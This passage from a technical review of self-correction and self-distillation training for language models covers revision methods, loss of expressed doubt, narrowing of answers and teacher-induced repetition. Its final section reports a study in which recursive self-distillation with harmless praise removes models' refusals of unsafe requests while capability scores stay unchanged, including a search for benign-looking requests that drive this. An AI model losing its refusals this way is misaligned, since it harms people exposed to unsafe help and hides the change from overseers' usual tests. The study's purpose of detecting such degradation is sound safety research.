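| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 4.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | 2.6 |
| STaR in the second stage | 56.2 | 58.4 | 2.2 |

Every change lowered the final accuracy. But without the bonus, the model solved only nine fewer of the 500 problems, and the figures appear to come from single runs, so that difference could be chance. The evidence for on-policy training is stronger, because the model solved 30 fewer problems when STaR replaced it in the second stage.

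The programming results are better evidence of real correction, because most of the gain from training came from additional repairs. After training on MBPP, Gemini 1.0 Pro raised its HumanEval score from 52.4 per cent on the first attempt to 64.6 on the second. It repaired 25 programs and broke 5, compared with 13 and 8 before training.

Revising some drafts also improved accuracy more than generating the same number of solutions independently. With a majority vote over 32 solutions per MATH problem, accuracy rose by 10.5 points when half the solutions were revisions of the other half, compared with 7.4 points when all 32 were independent drafts.

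The SCoRe model's accuracy rose only slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. If its repair and ruin rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have reached about 81 per cent by the tenth attempt, according to the formula used earlier for repeated revision. Kumar and colleagues, who trained the model on only one revision per draft, suggest that the distribution of answers shifts quickly as revisions accumulate. Another likely reason is that the problems the model still gets wrong after one revision tend to be the hardest to repair.

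### RevisionSE and model size

SCoRe needs an answer key or program tests during training, whereas RevisionSE, the knights-and-knaves loop of Qi and colleagues, relies on the model's own verdicts. RevisionSE uses the draft only as the rejected answer in a DPO pair, not as input, so training mainly teaches the model to write something like the revision on its first attempt. The evaluations accordingly score single answers.

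The table compares RevisionSE with training that uses an answer key to label the answers. The last column shows how much of that training's gain RevisionSE achieved.

| Model | Before training | RevisionSE | Answer key | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 16% |

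The 12B model's result may look better than it is, because the answer-key figures appear to come from training on sorted first drafts without revision. Combining an answer key with revision might widen the gap again.

Within the Gemma family, larger models benefited more. In one revision step, the 4B model corrected 27 wrong answers and ruined 12 right ones. Qi and colleagues say the 1B model corrected and ruined similar numbers of answers, especially on harder puzzles, but they give no counts. The 1B model solved only about 21 per cent of the easiest puzzles. At that accuracy, equal numbers would mean that revision was nearly four times as likely to ruin a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

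The 1B model was also a poor critic. It accepted 16 of 50 right answers and 15 of 50 wrong ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer was right.

Qwen2.5 7B gained far less than the smaller Gemma 3 4B, so size is not the only factor. Because Qwen started from a much lower accuracy, skill at the task may matter more than the number of parameters.

In a separate count of 100 puzzles, the 4B model needed three to five revision steps to reach a right answer in 87 puzzles, and fewer than three steps in only four puzzles. This is hard to reconcile with 27 repairs in a single step, unless the researchers chose the two samples differently.

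Training can also improve the critic. After one round of the variant that selects among drafts without revising them, the 4B model judged 72 of 100 answers correctly, up from 55. The 1B model improved only from 51 to 57. In both cases, a second round would filter drafts with a more accurate critic than the first round did.

### Keeping the mistake in the training text

He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, begin with a phase they call self-revision training. They had Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B answer 10,000 questions once each, separately for mathematics and programming, and a checker marked the answers. They then added "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." after wrong answers and "Let me rephrase the above solution." after right ones. The model wrote three continuations from each of these prompts, and the researchers kept about 6,000 examples in which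 the continuation reached the right answer.

The training loss has two parts. With c for the added sentence, they are

L_revision = −log π(y_revised | x, y_draft, c)

L_generation = −log π(y_draft, c, y_revised | x).

The first part of the loss trains the model to revise a draft given the added sentence, which states whether the draft is right. The second part, L_generation, trains it to produce the whole sequence from the question alone. By the chain rule, L_generation includes the term −log π(c | x, y_draft), which trains the model to judge whether a draft is right from only the question and the draft. It also includes −log π(y_draft | x), so the model learns to reproduce its wrong drafts along with their corrections.

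This makes answers longer. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the average length of Qwen's first answers grew from 3,708 to 8,458 tokens. A second phase of token-level self-teaching, explained in the next section, reduced it to 3,518.

Self-revision training raised average accuracy across eight mathematics and programming benchmarks from 49.8 to 57.6 per cent for Qwen and from 41.1 to 50.3 per cent for Olmo. Fine-tuning on correct first drafts raised it to 54.3 and 46.7 per cent. Some of the advantage may come from the longer answers, which let the model try a problem twice. However, the shorter answers after the second phase were more accurate, at 60.3 and 51.5 per cent, so the final accuracy does not require the extra length.

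Judging by pass@8, the models did not gain accuracy at the expense of alternative solutions. For Qwen, average pass@8 on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 66.7 to 70.4 per cent after self-revision training. Fine-tuning on correct first drafts raised it to 69.8 per cent, so revision contributed little to the increase.

To measure revision directly, the researchers had Qwen answer AIME problems and then revise, again adding the sentence that reveals whether the draft is right:

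| Training | First attempt | Revised attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| L_generation only | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| L_revision only | 62.1 | 66.7 |
| Both | 66.7 | 71.7 |

Training on the revision alone gives a larger gain from the second attempt, while training on the whole sequence gives a better first attempt. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 different problems, so results on a few of them can change these averages considerably.

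The five-point gain from revision is not comparable with SCoRe's 4.4 points on MATH, because SCoRe's model was not told whether its draft was wrong. A model that is told can keep its correct answers and retry only the wrong ones. Some of those retries would succeed even if the model ignored its first draft, and the study doesn't compare revision with such fresh attempts.

### How much depends on an outside check

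He, Kaur and colleagues also tested training on unfiltered revisions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The model solved 41.0 per cent of puzzles before training, 52.9 per cent after training on unfiltered revisions and 63.0 per cent after training on revisions that a checker had confirmed as correct. After training on correct first drafts, it solved 55.2 per cent.

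Training on unfiltered revisions raised accuracy by 12 points over the untrained model. The researchers conclude that noisy revisions "actively hurt", but their figures show only that these revisions helped less than filtered ones. This pattern agrees with the RevisionSE results, in which a sufficiently capable model improved without any outside check but usually did better with one.

The methods differ in what they require:

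| Method | Outside information in training | What the reviser is told about the draft |
|---|---|---|
| STaR and paired fine-tuning | Answer key, to sort right and wrong attempts | That it may contain an error |
| SCoRe | Answer key or program tests, to reward both attempts | That it may contain an error |
| RevisionSE | Only the puzzles | The model's own criticism |
| Self-revision training | Answer key or program tests, to mark drafts and filter revisions | Whether it is right |

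All the trained models can answer new questions without an answer key, but the revision test in *Self-Distillation Zero* requires one to determine whether a draft is correct.

SCoRe and self-revision training depend on checkable answers, which limits them to subjects such as mathematics and programming. For a medical explanation or a letter of complaint, a developer would have to replace the checker with a person or a learned judge. SCoRe's elevenfold weight on the second attempt would magnify a learned judge's errors.

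There is also little evidence on repeating these methods. Kumar and colleagues ran their two stages once, and the RevisionSE results come from one round of training. He, Kaur and colleagues used their improved Qwen model as the teacher for another round of the second phase, and accuracy on competition mathematics rose by at least three more points. The answer checker marked every draft in both rounds, so this result doesn't show what would happen in a loop where the model alone decides whether its drafts need revising.

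## Self-distillation from a better-informed copy of the model

A model can also learn from its own corrections without being fine-tuned on written revisions. In on-policy self-distillation, the model answers a question, and a second copy of the model receives extra information, such as a correct solution or an error message, followed by that answer. The second copy, called the teacher, assigns probabilities to the next token at each position in the answer, without generating any text. Training moves the first copy, the student, towards those probabilities. The second phase of *Self-Distillation Zero* works this way, with the student's draft and the checker's verdict as the extra information.

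Two methods from early 2026 made the idea popular. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), by Zhao and colleagues, gives the teacher a reference solution. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Hübotter and colleagues, gives the teacher either feedback from running the student's answer or another of the student's answers that a checker has marked correct. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review that focuses on mathematics, reports that the field had grown to more than two hundred works by August 2026.

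### One training step

Let y be the student's answer to prompt x, y_<n the part of it before token n, and c the extra information. The loss is

L = Σ_n KL( π(· | x, y_<n) ‖ π_T(· | x, c, y_<n) ),

where π_T is the teacher. The update changes only the student. OPSD swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence and averages over the length of the answer.

Suppose that halfway through an answer the student gives "Wait" a probability of 30 per cent and "So" 70 per cent. The teacher is also given the solution, which shows that the draft is on the right track, and it gives "Wait" 5 per cent and "So" 95 per cent. The loss at this position is 0.32, or 0.20 with the arguments swapped. Either way, it is zero only when the student also gives "Wait" 5 per cent.

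Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for the whole answer, so the model gets little information about which tokens were good. Self-distillation supplies a target for every token. Robert and Qader report that the original OPSD experiments needed one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per question, while the reinforcement learning baseline sampled eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each. But the saving in compute is smaller than the saving in tokens. In an equal-budget comparison on Qwen3 8B, a training step took 20.6 seconds with OPSD and 11.2 seconds with reinforcement learning.

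### The mismatch that goes and the loop that stays

In on-policy self-distillation, the student generates every answer it trains on. This avoids the mismatch that weakened paired fine-tuning, where the training data contained an older model's mistakes rather than the student's own.

A different mismatch remains because the teacher's predictions depend on information the student will not have. In the example, the teacher gives "Wait" a low probability because it has information showing that the draft is right. The student learns to produce "Wait" less often without having that information.

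The teacher is also a copy of the student, so a change in the student can come back as a change in the targets. To slow this down, developers often let the teacher's weights follow the student's as a moving average:

θ_T ← (1 − a) θ_T + a θ.

SDPO uses a = 0.05, so the starting weights make up half of the teacher after 14 steps and less than 1 per cent after 100. Setting a to zero freezes the teacher, so its weights no longer depend on the student's. But the student still influences its own targets if the teacher is given one of the student's correct answers as extra information.

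### Shorter answers and less doubt

A teacher that has seen the solution writes differently from a student that has not. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this difference before any training. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, 100 mathematics problems that it solved between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the time. They counted how often its answers used ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

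| What the model saw besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The full solution made the answers seven times shorter and also cut the density of doubt words by two thirds.

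Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written either with or without the solution in view. Training on answers written without the solution lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 only slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent. Training on answers written with the solution lowered it to 20.2 per cent, and lowered accuracy on the easier MATH500 from 92.2 to 65.5 per cent. Both training sets contained only correct answers, so a filter for correctness would have accepted all of them. But one set was about six times as long as the other, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of losing expressions of doubt from the effect of losing the reasoning that went with them.

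On-policy training also made the models worse, though it did less damage than fine-tuning on the short answers. Kim and colleagues trained on DAPO-Math-17k with SDPO and a frozen teacher that saw the full solution. Scores fell by 40.7 per cent for the DeepSeek model, 12.1 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 45.9 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B, apparently relative to each model's starting score on AIME 2024. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question, raised the DeepSeek model's score from 54.7 to 56.0. Removing the reasoning from the solution that the teacher saw reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The self-distillation runs used a learning rate ten times that of the GRPO runs, but lowering it to the same value only delayed the decline.

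One AIME problem shows how the answers went wrong. The task is to count the ways to fill a two-by-three grid with digits so that two sums equal given values. The self-distilled model correctly found that each column's digits must add up to 9, which leaves ten choices per column, and answered 1,000. It had also worked out that the top row must add up to 8, but did not apply this condition to the count. The GRPO model checked its work repeatedly and reached the correct answer, 45.

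To test whether the loss of expressed doubt causes the decline, the researchers ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words, even in correct answers. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. Suppressing these words can therefore lower accuracy even without a teacher. The words may matter mainly because a model that writes "Wait" tends to check its work next.

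Instructing the teacher to express uncertainty was not enough. Given this instruction and the full solution, the model used 31 doubt words per answer, up from 9 without the instruction but still far below the 183 it used when it had no solution. Training with this teacher again lowered accuracy substantially.

When Kim and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek run with a moving teacher, at an update rate of 0.05, answers shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further than with the frozen teacher. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a more confident student produces a more confident teacher. The comparison covers only one model, but the result is consistent with this explanation.

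### Where the method helps

In chemistry, physics, biology, materials science, tool use and programming, Hübotter and colleagues had found that SDPO was more accurate than GRPO and gave much shorter answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from the mathematics results to how closely the test resembles the training. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and a tenth of them are used for testing. The programming experiment trained and tested on the same 131 problems, although it kept some of the checks hidden during training. In the mathematics experiment, the model trained on about 14,000 different problems and was tested on others.

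They tested this explanation by training Qwen3 8B, with its long reasoning switched off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. The smallest training sets gave the worst results on unfamiliar competition problems. A developer who tests only on questions similar to the training problems would miss this weakness.

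Self-distillation can also help when the teacher reasons more carefully than the student. Qwen3 models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer ("thinking") or skip it. In the original OPSD experiments, the teacher had thinking switched on and the student had it switched off. In the figures that Robert and Qader cite, Qwen3 1.7B improved from 36.7 per cent on AIME 2025 to 43.9 at its best checkpoint and finished training at 41.1. When Kim and colleagues tried this combination, performance rose at first and then steadily declined.

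### Doubt words and accuracy can come apart

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "thinking collapse" as a sharp fall in the number of doubt words per 1,000 tokens, and looks for the tokens at which the doubt disappears. This is a change in the model's habit of expressing doubt rather than model collapse, although rare lines of reasoning may disappear along with that habit.

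One experiment compared the student's most likely next token with the teacher's across 800 answers written by the student, Qwen3 1.7B. At 9,807 positions, the student's was a word expressing doubt and the teacher's was not. Nearly all of these positions were in the half of the text where the student's entropy was highest, and two thirds were in the top tenth. Training the student to match the teacher therefore discourages expressions of doubt most strongly where the student's next token is most uncertain.

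The researchers then trained the model while leaving some tokens out of the loss. The teacher was frozen in every run.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.3 | 38.1 |
| None | 7.9 | 33.9 |
| The 20% with the highest entropy | 9.8 | 31.4 |
| The 50% with the highest entropy | 10.7 | 33.9 |
| The 50% with the lowest entropy | 7.6 | 31.9 |

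Excluding the more uncertain half of the tokens from training restored all the doubt words, but accuracy was no better than with ordinary self-distillation. Peng and colleagues say this is because the exclusion also removes the teacher's useful corrections. That would explain why accuracy did not improve, but not why it was four points below the untrained model's. Either training on the remaining tokens itself lowers accuracy, or chance accounts for part of the difference, since each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points.

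Their remedy keeps the uncertain tokens in the loss but changes the target. It applies to the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy, and only where the student gives its chosen token a higher probability than the teacher does. There, the target becomes a mixture of the frozen starting model, π_0, and the teacher:

target = U · π_0 + (1 − U) · π_T, with U = σ( P_s log(P_s/P_t) ).

P_s and P_t are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the token the student chose, and σ is the logistic function. In the "Wait" example, P_s is 0.30 and P_t is 0.05, so U is 0.63. If the starting model's probability for "Wait" is also 0.30, the target is 0.21 instead of the teacher's 0.05.

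The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The fixed mixture sets U to 0.5 at the same tokens.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary self-distillation | Fixed mixture | Adaptive mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 69.2 | 67.0 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.8 | 47.7 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 35.6 | 33.7 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from undoing harm. The adaptive mixture gained between 0.2 and 2 points over no training at all. It did little better than the fixed mixture, which is unsurprising because the formula never gives a U below 0.5 at the tokens it protects.

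On AIME 2025, the adaptive mixture raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy to 40.6 per cent, above the untrained model, with only 8.6 doubt words per 1,000 tokens. Given this result and the runs that left tokens out, the density of doubt words is a useful warning sign but a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, since a developer could restore the words without improving the model's reasoning.

### Two equally correct answers

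Self-distillation can also make a model's correct answers less varied. Ideal reinforcement learning, like an ideal filter, leaves the ratio of two answers' probabilities unchanged if it rewards them equally. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, prove that self-distillation can change this ratio when the teacher sees a sampled correct answer, called a demonstration.

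Let π_0 be the starting model, which also serves as the frozen teacher, and let β be the strength of a KL penalty towards it. If the starting model gives correct answer y₁ k times the probability of correct answer y₂, the best student gives them the ratio

k · exp( E_c[ i(y₁; c) − i(y₂; c) ] / (1 + β) ), with i(y; c) = log( π_0(y | x, c)/π_0(y | x) ).

The quantity i(y; c) measures how much demonstration c raises the model's probability of answer y. Correctness enters the formula only through the demonstrations, which are all correct.

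Suppose the model gives y₁ 75 per cent of the time and y₂ 25 per cent, so k = 3, and seeing a demonstration of either answer triples that answer's odds. After a demonstration of y₁, the teacher gives y₁ 90 per cent of the time. After a demonstration of y₂, it gives each answer 50 per cent of the time. The difference in brackets is log 3 for the first demonstration and −log 3 for the second. If the demonstrations come from the model's own answers, three quarters of them show y₁, and the expected difference is half of log 3, or 0.55.

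Without a KL penalty, the ratio rises from 3 to 5.2, and the share of y₁ rises from 75 to 84 per cent. At β = 1, the ratio is 3.9 and the share is 80 per cent. Ideal reinforcement learning would leave the share at 75 per cent.

The proof uses the KL divergence with the student as the first argument. If the arguments are swapped, as in OPSD, the best student without a penalty is the plain average of the two teacher distributions, which again gives y₁ a probability of 80 per cent. Swapping the arguments reduces the narrowing here but does not prevent it.

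Frozen and moving teachers give different results over repeated rounds. If each round's student becomes the next teacher and supplies the next demonstrations, the share of y₁ rises from 75 to 84, 92 and 96 per cent over three rounds, assuming that a demonstration still triples the odds. If the teacher stays frozen while the current student supplies the demonstrations, the share levels off at 87 per cent. With a frozen teacher, the share would not change if the two demonstrations appeared equally often. This assumes that the teacher reacts equally strongly to both, but a real teacher may follow a demonstration more readily if its style is familiar.

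### Paths, science questions and sampled demonstrations

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested the theory on a task where they could count different solutions. Each problem describes a network in which several chains of related words, such as names of birds or fruits, lead out from a starting point. Some chains end at the target and others at a decoy. Any path to the target earns the full reward, but in training some paths were shorter and easier than others.

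On larger networks, Qwen3 1.7B found a path on the first attempt more often after self-distillation than after GRPO. Additional attempts hardly helped, because the model kept using the same kinds of chain. In a harder test, the researchers removed one link from the chains leading to one of the two target points, so a model had to have learned more than the easy routes. The self-distilled model solved none of these problems. All runs included a KL penalty towards the starting model, but it evidently was not enough to prevent this failure.

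Demonstrations from outside did not fix this. The researchers showed the teacher increasingly varied sets of correct paths from other trained models, but the student's own paths remained uniform at every level of variety. Robert and Qader draw the practical lesson that demonstrations "must be diverse as well as correct", but this experiment suggests that diverse demonstrations are not enough. One possible reason is that the researchers used a moving teacher here, while the proof assumes a frozen one.

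On science questions, self-distillation again did better with one attempt and worse with sixteen:

| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

These averages cover four subjects. In materials science, Olmo showed the opposite pattern, with a higher pass@16 after self-distillation (84.1) than after GRPO (79.6). Averaging the losses from three demonstrations per answer didn't restore diversity, and the formula gives no reason to expect it to, because it already includes the average over demonstrations.

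The science results are weaker evidence than those from the network task. The questions are multiple choice, so varied guesses can produce a high pass@16, as with the common-sense questions in an earlier section. The table also compares two trained models without the untrained model's scores, so it cannot show that self-distillation reduced diversity from its starting level. Robert and Qader nonetheless describe similar figures from the same experiment as a rise and a fall caused by self-distillation.

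Kim and colleagues do report accuracy before training, on problems with open answers. When they trained Qwen3 8B with thinking off, its average accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 25 to 23 per cent, and its pass@16 fell by more.

Entropy would not have been a reliable warning in these experiments. In the DeepSeek model that Kim and colleagues trained, average entropy per token fell from 0.378 to 0.248. On the science questions, however, the self-distilled models had higher entropy but lower pass@16 than the GRPO models, which is possible because a model can vary its wording and still reach the same answer.

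### What the teacher should see

At each token, the teacher's signal is log( π(token | x, c)/π(token | x) ), the same quantity as i(y; c) but for one token. When c is a full solution, it raises the probability of everything the solution implies and lowers that of "maybe" and "wait". From this, Robert and Qader derive the rule that extra information is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it will see in use. They trace the rule to earlier work in robotics and use it to rank a bare final answer as the riskiest kind of information and partial feedback on errors as one of the safest.

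They concede that the evidence only partly supports this ranking and that some of it contradicts it. In a study they review, by Kaur and colleagues, a teacher that was given only the final answer left the student close to the starting model, while full demonstrations did harm when the model was allowed long answers. Kim and colleagues likewise found that a solution with its reasoning did more damage than one without.

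The evidence for feedback that stays close to the draft fits the rule better. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the correct steps of the student's answer word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the student's style. Students scored 5.27 points higher when their teacher saw this version than when it saw the reference solution.

A likely reason is that a light revision departs less from what the student would have written anyway. Suppose a ten-step solution has one wrong step. An expert's solution may use another method and differ from the draft at all ten steps, so a student trained on it must change its style as well as correct its mistake. A revision of the draft differs only at the wrong step. Kara and Ersoy observed this pattern in the teacher's probabilities. The reference solution changed them at every token, including the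 correct ones, while the aligned critique changed them only where the draft was wrong. The advantage depends on the critic finding the mistake. If the model has to criticise itself without an answer key, the errors described in earlier sections return.

Robert and Qader point out that when the teacher sees a human solution, real data enter every step, but only through the teacher's prompt. The student never trains on the human text itself, so a human solution can correct the student's mathematics without restoring forms of reasoning that the solution leaves out. If the demonstrations are the student's own correct answers, no human text enters at all.

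### When the teacher rewards repetition

Even a competent teacher can be a bad judge of the student's answers. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied on-policy training with separate teacher models, which gives the same kind of token-level signal without the extra information. They start from the identity

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = E_π[log π_T] + entropy of π,

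so reducing the divergence at a given position amounts to using the teacher's log-probability as a reward, with a bonus for variety.

A 1.5-billion-parameter student improved from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent on three years of AIME problems when its teacher was JustRL-1.5B, a model trained by reinforcement learning. The training did not visibly expand the set of problems the student could solve. The researchers sampled 256 answers per problem from the student before and after training, and up to 1,024 from the untrained student on problems that only the trained one had solved. After the extra sampling and a check of solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The untrained student had solved 73 problems and the trained one 65. This difference exaggerates any loss because only the untrained student got extra attempts, but the result agrees with the sharpening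 seen in filtering and in reinforcement learning.

With Qwen3 4B as the teacher and the base version of Qwen3 1.7B as the student, training raised accuracy from 0.2 to 5.4 per cent, but 99.4 per cent of the student's answers reached the length limit and 38 per cent contained severe repetition. The teacher's own answers contained no severe repetition, but even before training, the student answers it scored highest were unusually long and repetitive. Repetition is easy to predict, so a teacher that has to continue the student's text may well give repeated text a high probability.

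The loss fell smoothly during this run, as it did in the successful one. A developer watching only the loss would have seen no problem, because the student was learning exactly what the teacher rewarded.

Cui and colleagues then excluded answers that reached the length limit from the loss. Average accuracy on four competitions rose from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent, even though only about a tenth of the sampled answers still counted towards training in the end. The gains with two larger teachers were 0.5 and 2.6 points. Fine-tuning the student on good examples first avoided the repetition from the start and led to 16.4 per cent accuracy, but that student was also better before distillation began.

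A teacher that is a copy of the student might be no better at rejecting repetition, since it has the same tendencies. The study did not test this, and a reference solution in the teacher's prompt could change the outcome.

### Comparing the stabilisers

The proposed remedies act on different parts of the process:

| Stabiliser | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen teacher | Keeps the teacher at its starting weights | Better than slow averaging for Kim and colleagues, but reasoning still worsened |
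| Slow averaging | Lets the teacher follow the student gradually | Good first-attempt scores in science; shorter, less accurate answers in mathematics |
| Clipping | Limits how much one vocabulary item can add to the loss at a position | Part of the original OPSD, with no separate test among these results |
| Leaving out uncertain tokens | Removes the teacher's influence where the student hesitates | Restored doubt words but not accuracy for Peng and colleagues |
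| Mixing in the starting model | Softens the target at uncertain tokens | Accuracy at or slightly above the untrained model |
| Leaving out overlong answers | Stops training on text that reaches the length limit | Reduced repetition for Cui and colleagues |

Freezing the teacher requires the fewest resources of these options and has the clearest rationale, but it protects a model only within a single training run. If a developer trains in several rounds and starts each one with the latest model as both student and teacher, the teacher still changes in large steps between rounds. To keep the protection, the developer would have to use the first model as the teacher in every round and give up whatever a better teacher could add.

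A less obvious effect of clipping is that it can preserve hesitation. In OPSD's version of the loss, the "Wait" example has a term of 0.29 for "So" and one of −0.09 for "Wait". If the limit were 0.1, the term for "So" would count as a constant and stop influencing the update. The remaining term falls when the student gives "Wait" a higher probability, so the update would favor hesitating at this position. Clipping would also suppress a strong correction that the student needed, because the limit depends only on a term's size, not on whether the correction changes style or substance.

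Other selective losses try to make that distinction. Entropy-Aware OPD, another method in Robert and Qader's review, normally uses the KL divergence with the student first and adds the version with the teacher first where the teacher is uncertain, so that the student keeps several continuations open. This uses about 4.5 per cent more compute per step. It offers less protection against a teacher that has been given the solution, because such a teacher is seldom uncertain. Armandpour and colleagues estimate that training only on tokens where the teacher pushes towards a correct answer would make the signal ten to fifteen times better. But identifying those tokens requires knowing how the answer turns out, and by August 2026 no method had turned the estimate into an actual gain.

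## Changes in safety behaviour and social bias over repeated rounds

The Llama 3 8B model that learned from its own revisions became safer, but some of its answers became repetitive loops. Conversely, a model can keep writing fluently and solving mathematics problems while it gradually stops refusing harmful requests.

### Losing refusals under praise

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on 20 harmful requests, which both models at first refused or answered safely. The teacher's only extra information was a short, harmless remark such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". In the off-policy version, the model wrote its answer with the remark in its prompt, while in the on-policy version the remark came after the answer. The updated model became the teacher after each answer, so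 one epoch consisted of 20 rounds.

The researchers measured compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests. With "Excellent", off-policy training raised compliance from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen after six epochs, and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 after four. On-policy training raised it to between 47 and 57 per cent after 30 to 50 epochs. Scores on school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so an ordinary capability test would not have detected the change.

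With the control remark "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same. It also did not rise in two other controls, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on the starting model's 20 safe answers or distilled from a teacher frozen at its starting weights. This is good evidence that the recursion matters. But both of these controls also reused the same 20 answers, so they cannot show whether a changing teacher is enough to raise compliance or the model also has to write new answers.

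In a more realistic test, a second model played a friendly user who was instructed to respond positively and accept refusals. Qwen's compliance rose from 31 per cent to as much as 55 per cent on-policy and 64 per cent off-policy. In the on-policy runs, the simulated user praised everything the model wrote, including unsafe answers once they appeared.

### Broken text and the choice of epoch

If this training continues long enough, the answers degenerate, for example by repeating the remark. A judge that mistakes broken text for compliance could then make a model that has only degenerated look misaligned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used a language model to find broken answers, and excluded every version of a model that gave more than 5 per cent broken answers. Even if the compliance judge counted all the remaining broken answers as compliance, they would explain only about 5 of the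 66 percentage points by which Qwen's compliance rose.

The exclusion covers only mechanical faults such as repetition and gibberish, so it does not remove fluent answers that would be of little use to a wrongdoer, such as Qwen's guide to killing a polar bear with a broadsword.

Among the versions that passed, the researchers used a separate set of questions to pick the epoch with the worst combined safety score, then reported that epoch's results. Using separate questions prevents a chance result from inflating the final figure, but the figure still describes the worst point of each run. A developer who stopped after a fixed number of epochs would usually find a smaller effect. The results for the control remark also come from its worst epoch, which makes the lack of a clear increase more convincing.

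### How a harmless remark could remove refusals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the remark slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first words, and that recursion amplifies this change. Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request once in 10,000 attempts, and the remark raises those odds by 10 per cent. A student that matches a frozen teacher stops at about 1.1 in 10,000. If each student becomes the next teacher and the remark keeps the same effect, the model complies half the time after 97 rounds.

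This simple account does not fit every case. When the researchers added the harmless remarks to the starting models' prompts, the models complied about as often as before or less often. The researchers could have missed a very small increase, but if a remark makes the starting model refuse more often, its effect must change during training.

The paper's evidence is that the trained model diverges from the original mostly in the first few tokens. But most of Qwen's refusals began with "I'm sorry", so any training that replaced refusals with compliance would produce this pattern. A better test would repeat the training with a penalty for changes to the first few tokens and check whether the model still refuses.

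The effect also grew with model size. Compliance rose by 64 points for Qwen3 32B but fell slightly for the 0.6B model. The researchers attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to information in the prompt. However, the smaller models complied more often to begin with, so their scores had less room to rise.

### Harmless training requests

In early trials, self-distillation on random harmless requests did not cause misalignment. The researchers then used an already misaligned model to help search for harmless requests whose updates would make compliance more likely. Training on these raised off-policy compliance to 83 per cent for Qwen and 70 per cent for Phi-4. On StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful answers are, the two models reached only 24 and 21 per cent. These results show that harmless requests can cause misalignment, but because the requests were chosen deliberately,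 they give little evidence of how often it would happen by accident.

They also tried the reverse, training the models on the 20 harmless requests that the search rated least dangerous. Qwen's compliance fell from 31 per cent to 28 per cent with off-policy training and to 23 per cent with on-policy training. Phi-4's rose from 26 per cent to 55 and 47 per cent respectively. The early null result may therefore be unreliable, at least for Phi-4.

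Mixing harmful and random harmless requests also gave uneven results. With 5 harmful requests out of 20, on-policy training lowered Qwen's compliance to 14 per cent but raised Phi-4's to 75 per cent. Phi-4's compliance reached 99 per cent after off-policy training with 15 harmful requests, compared with 94 per cent when all 20 were harmful, although the researchers say mixtures had a weaker effect than harmful requests alone. The training settings varied, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the mixture.

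### Gender gaps in synthetic biographies

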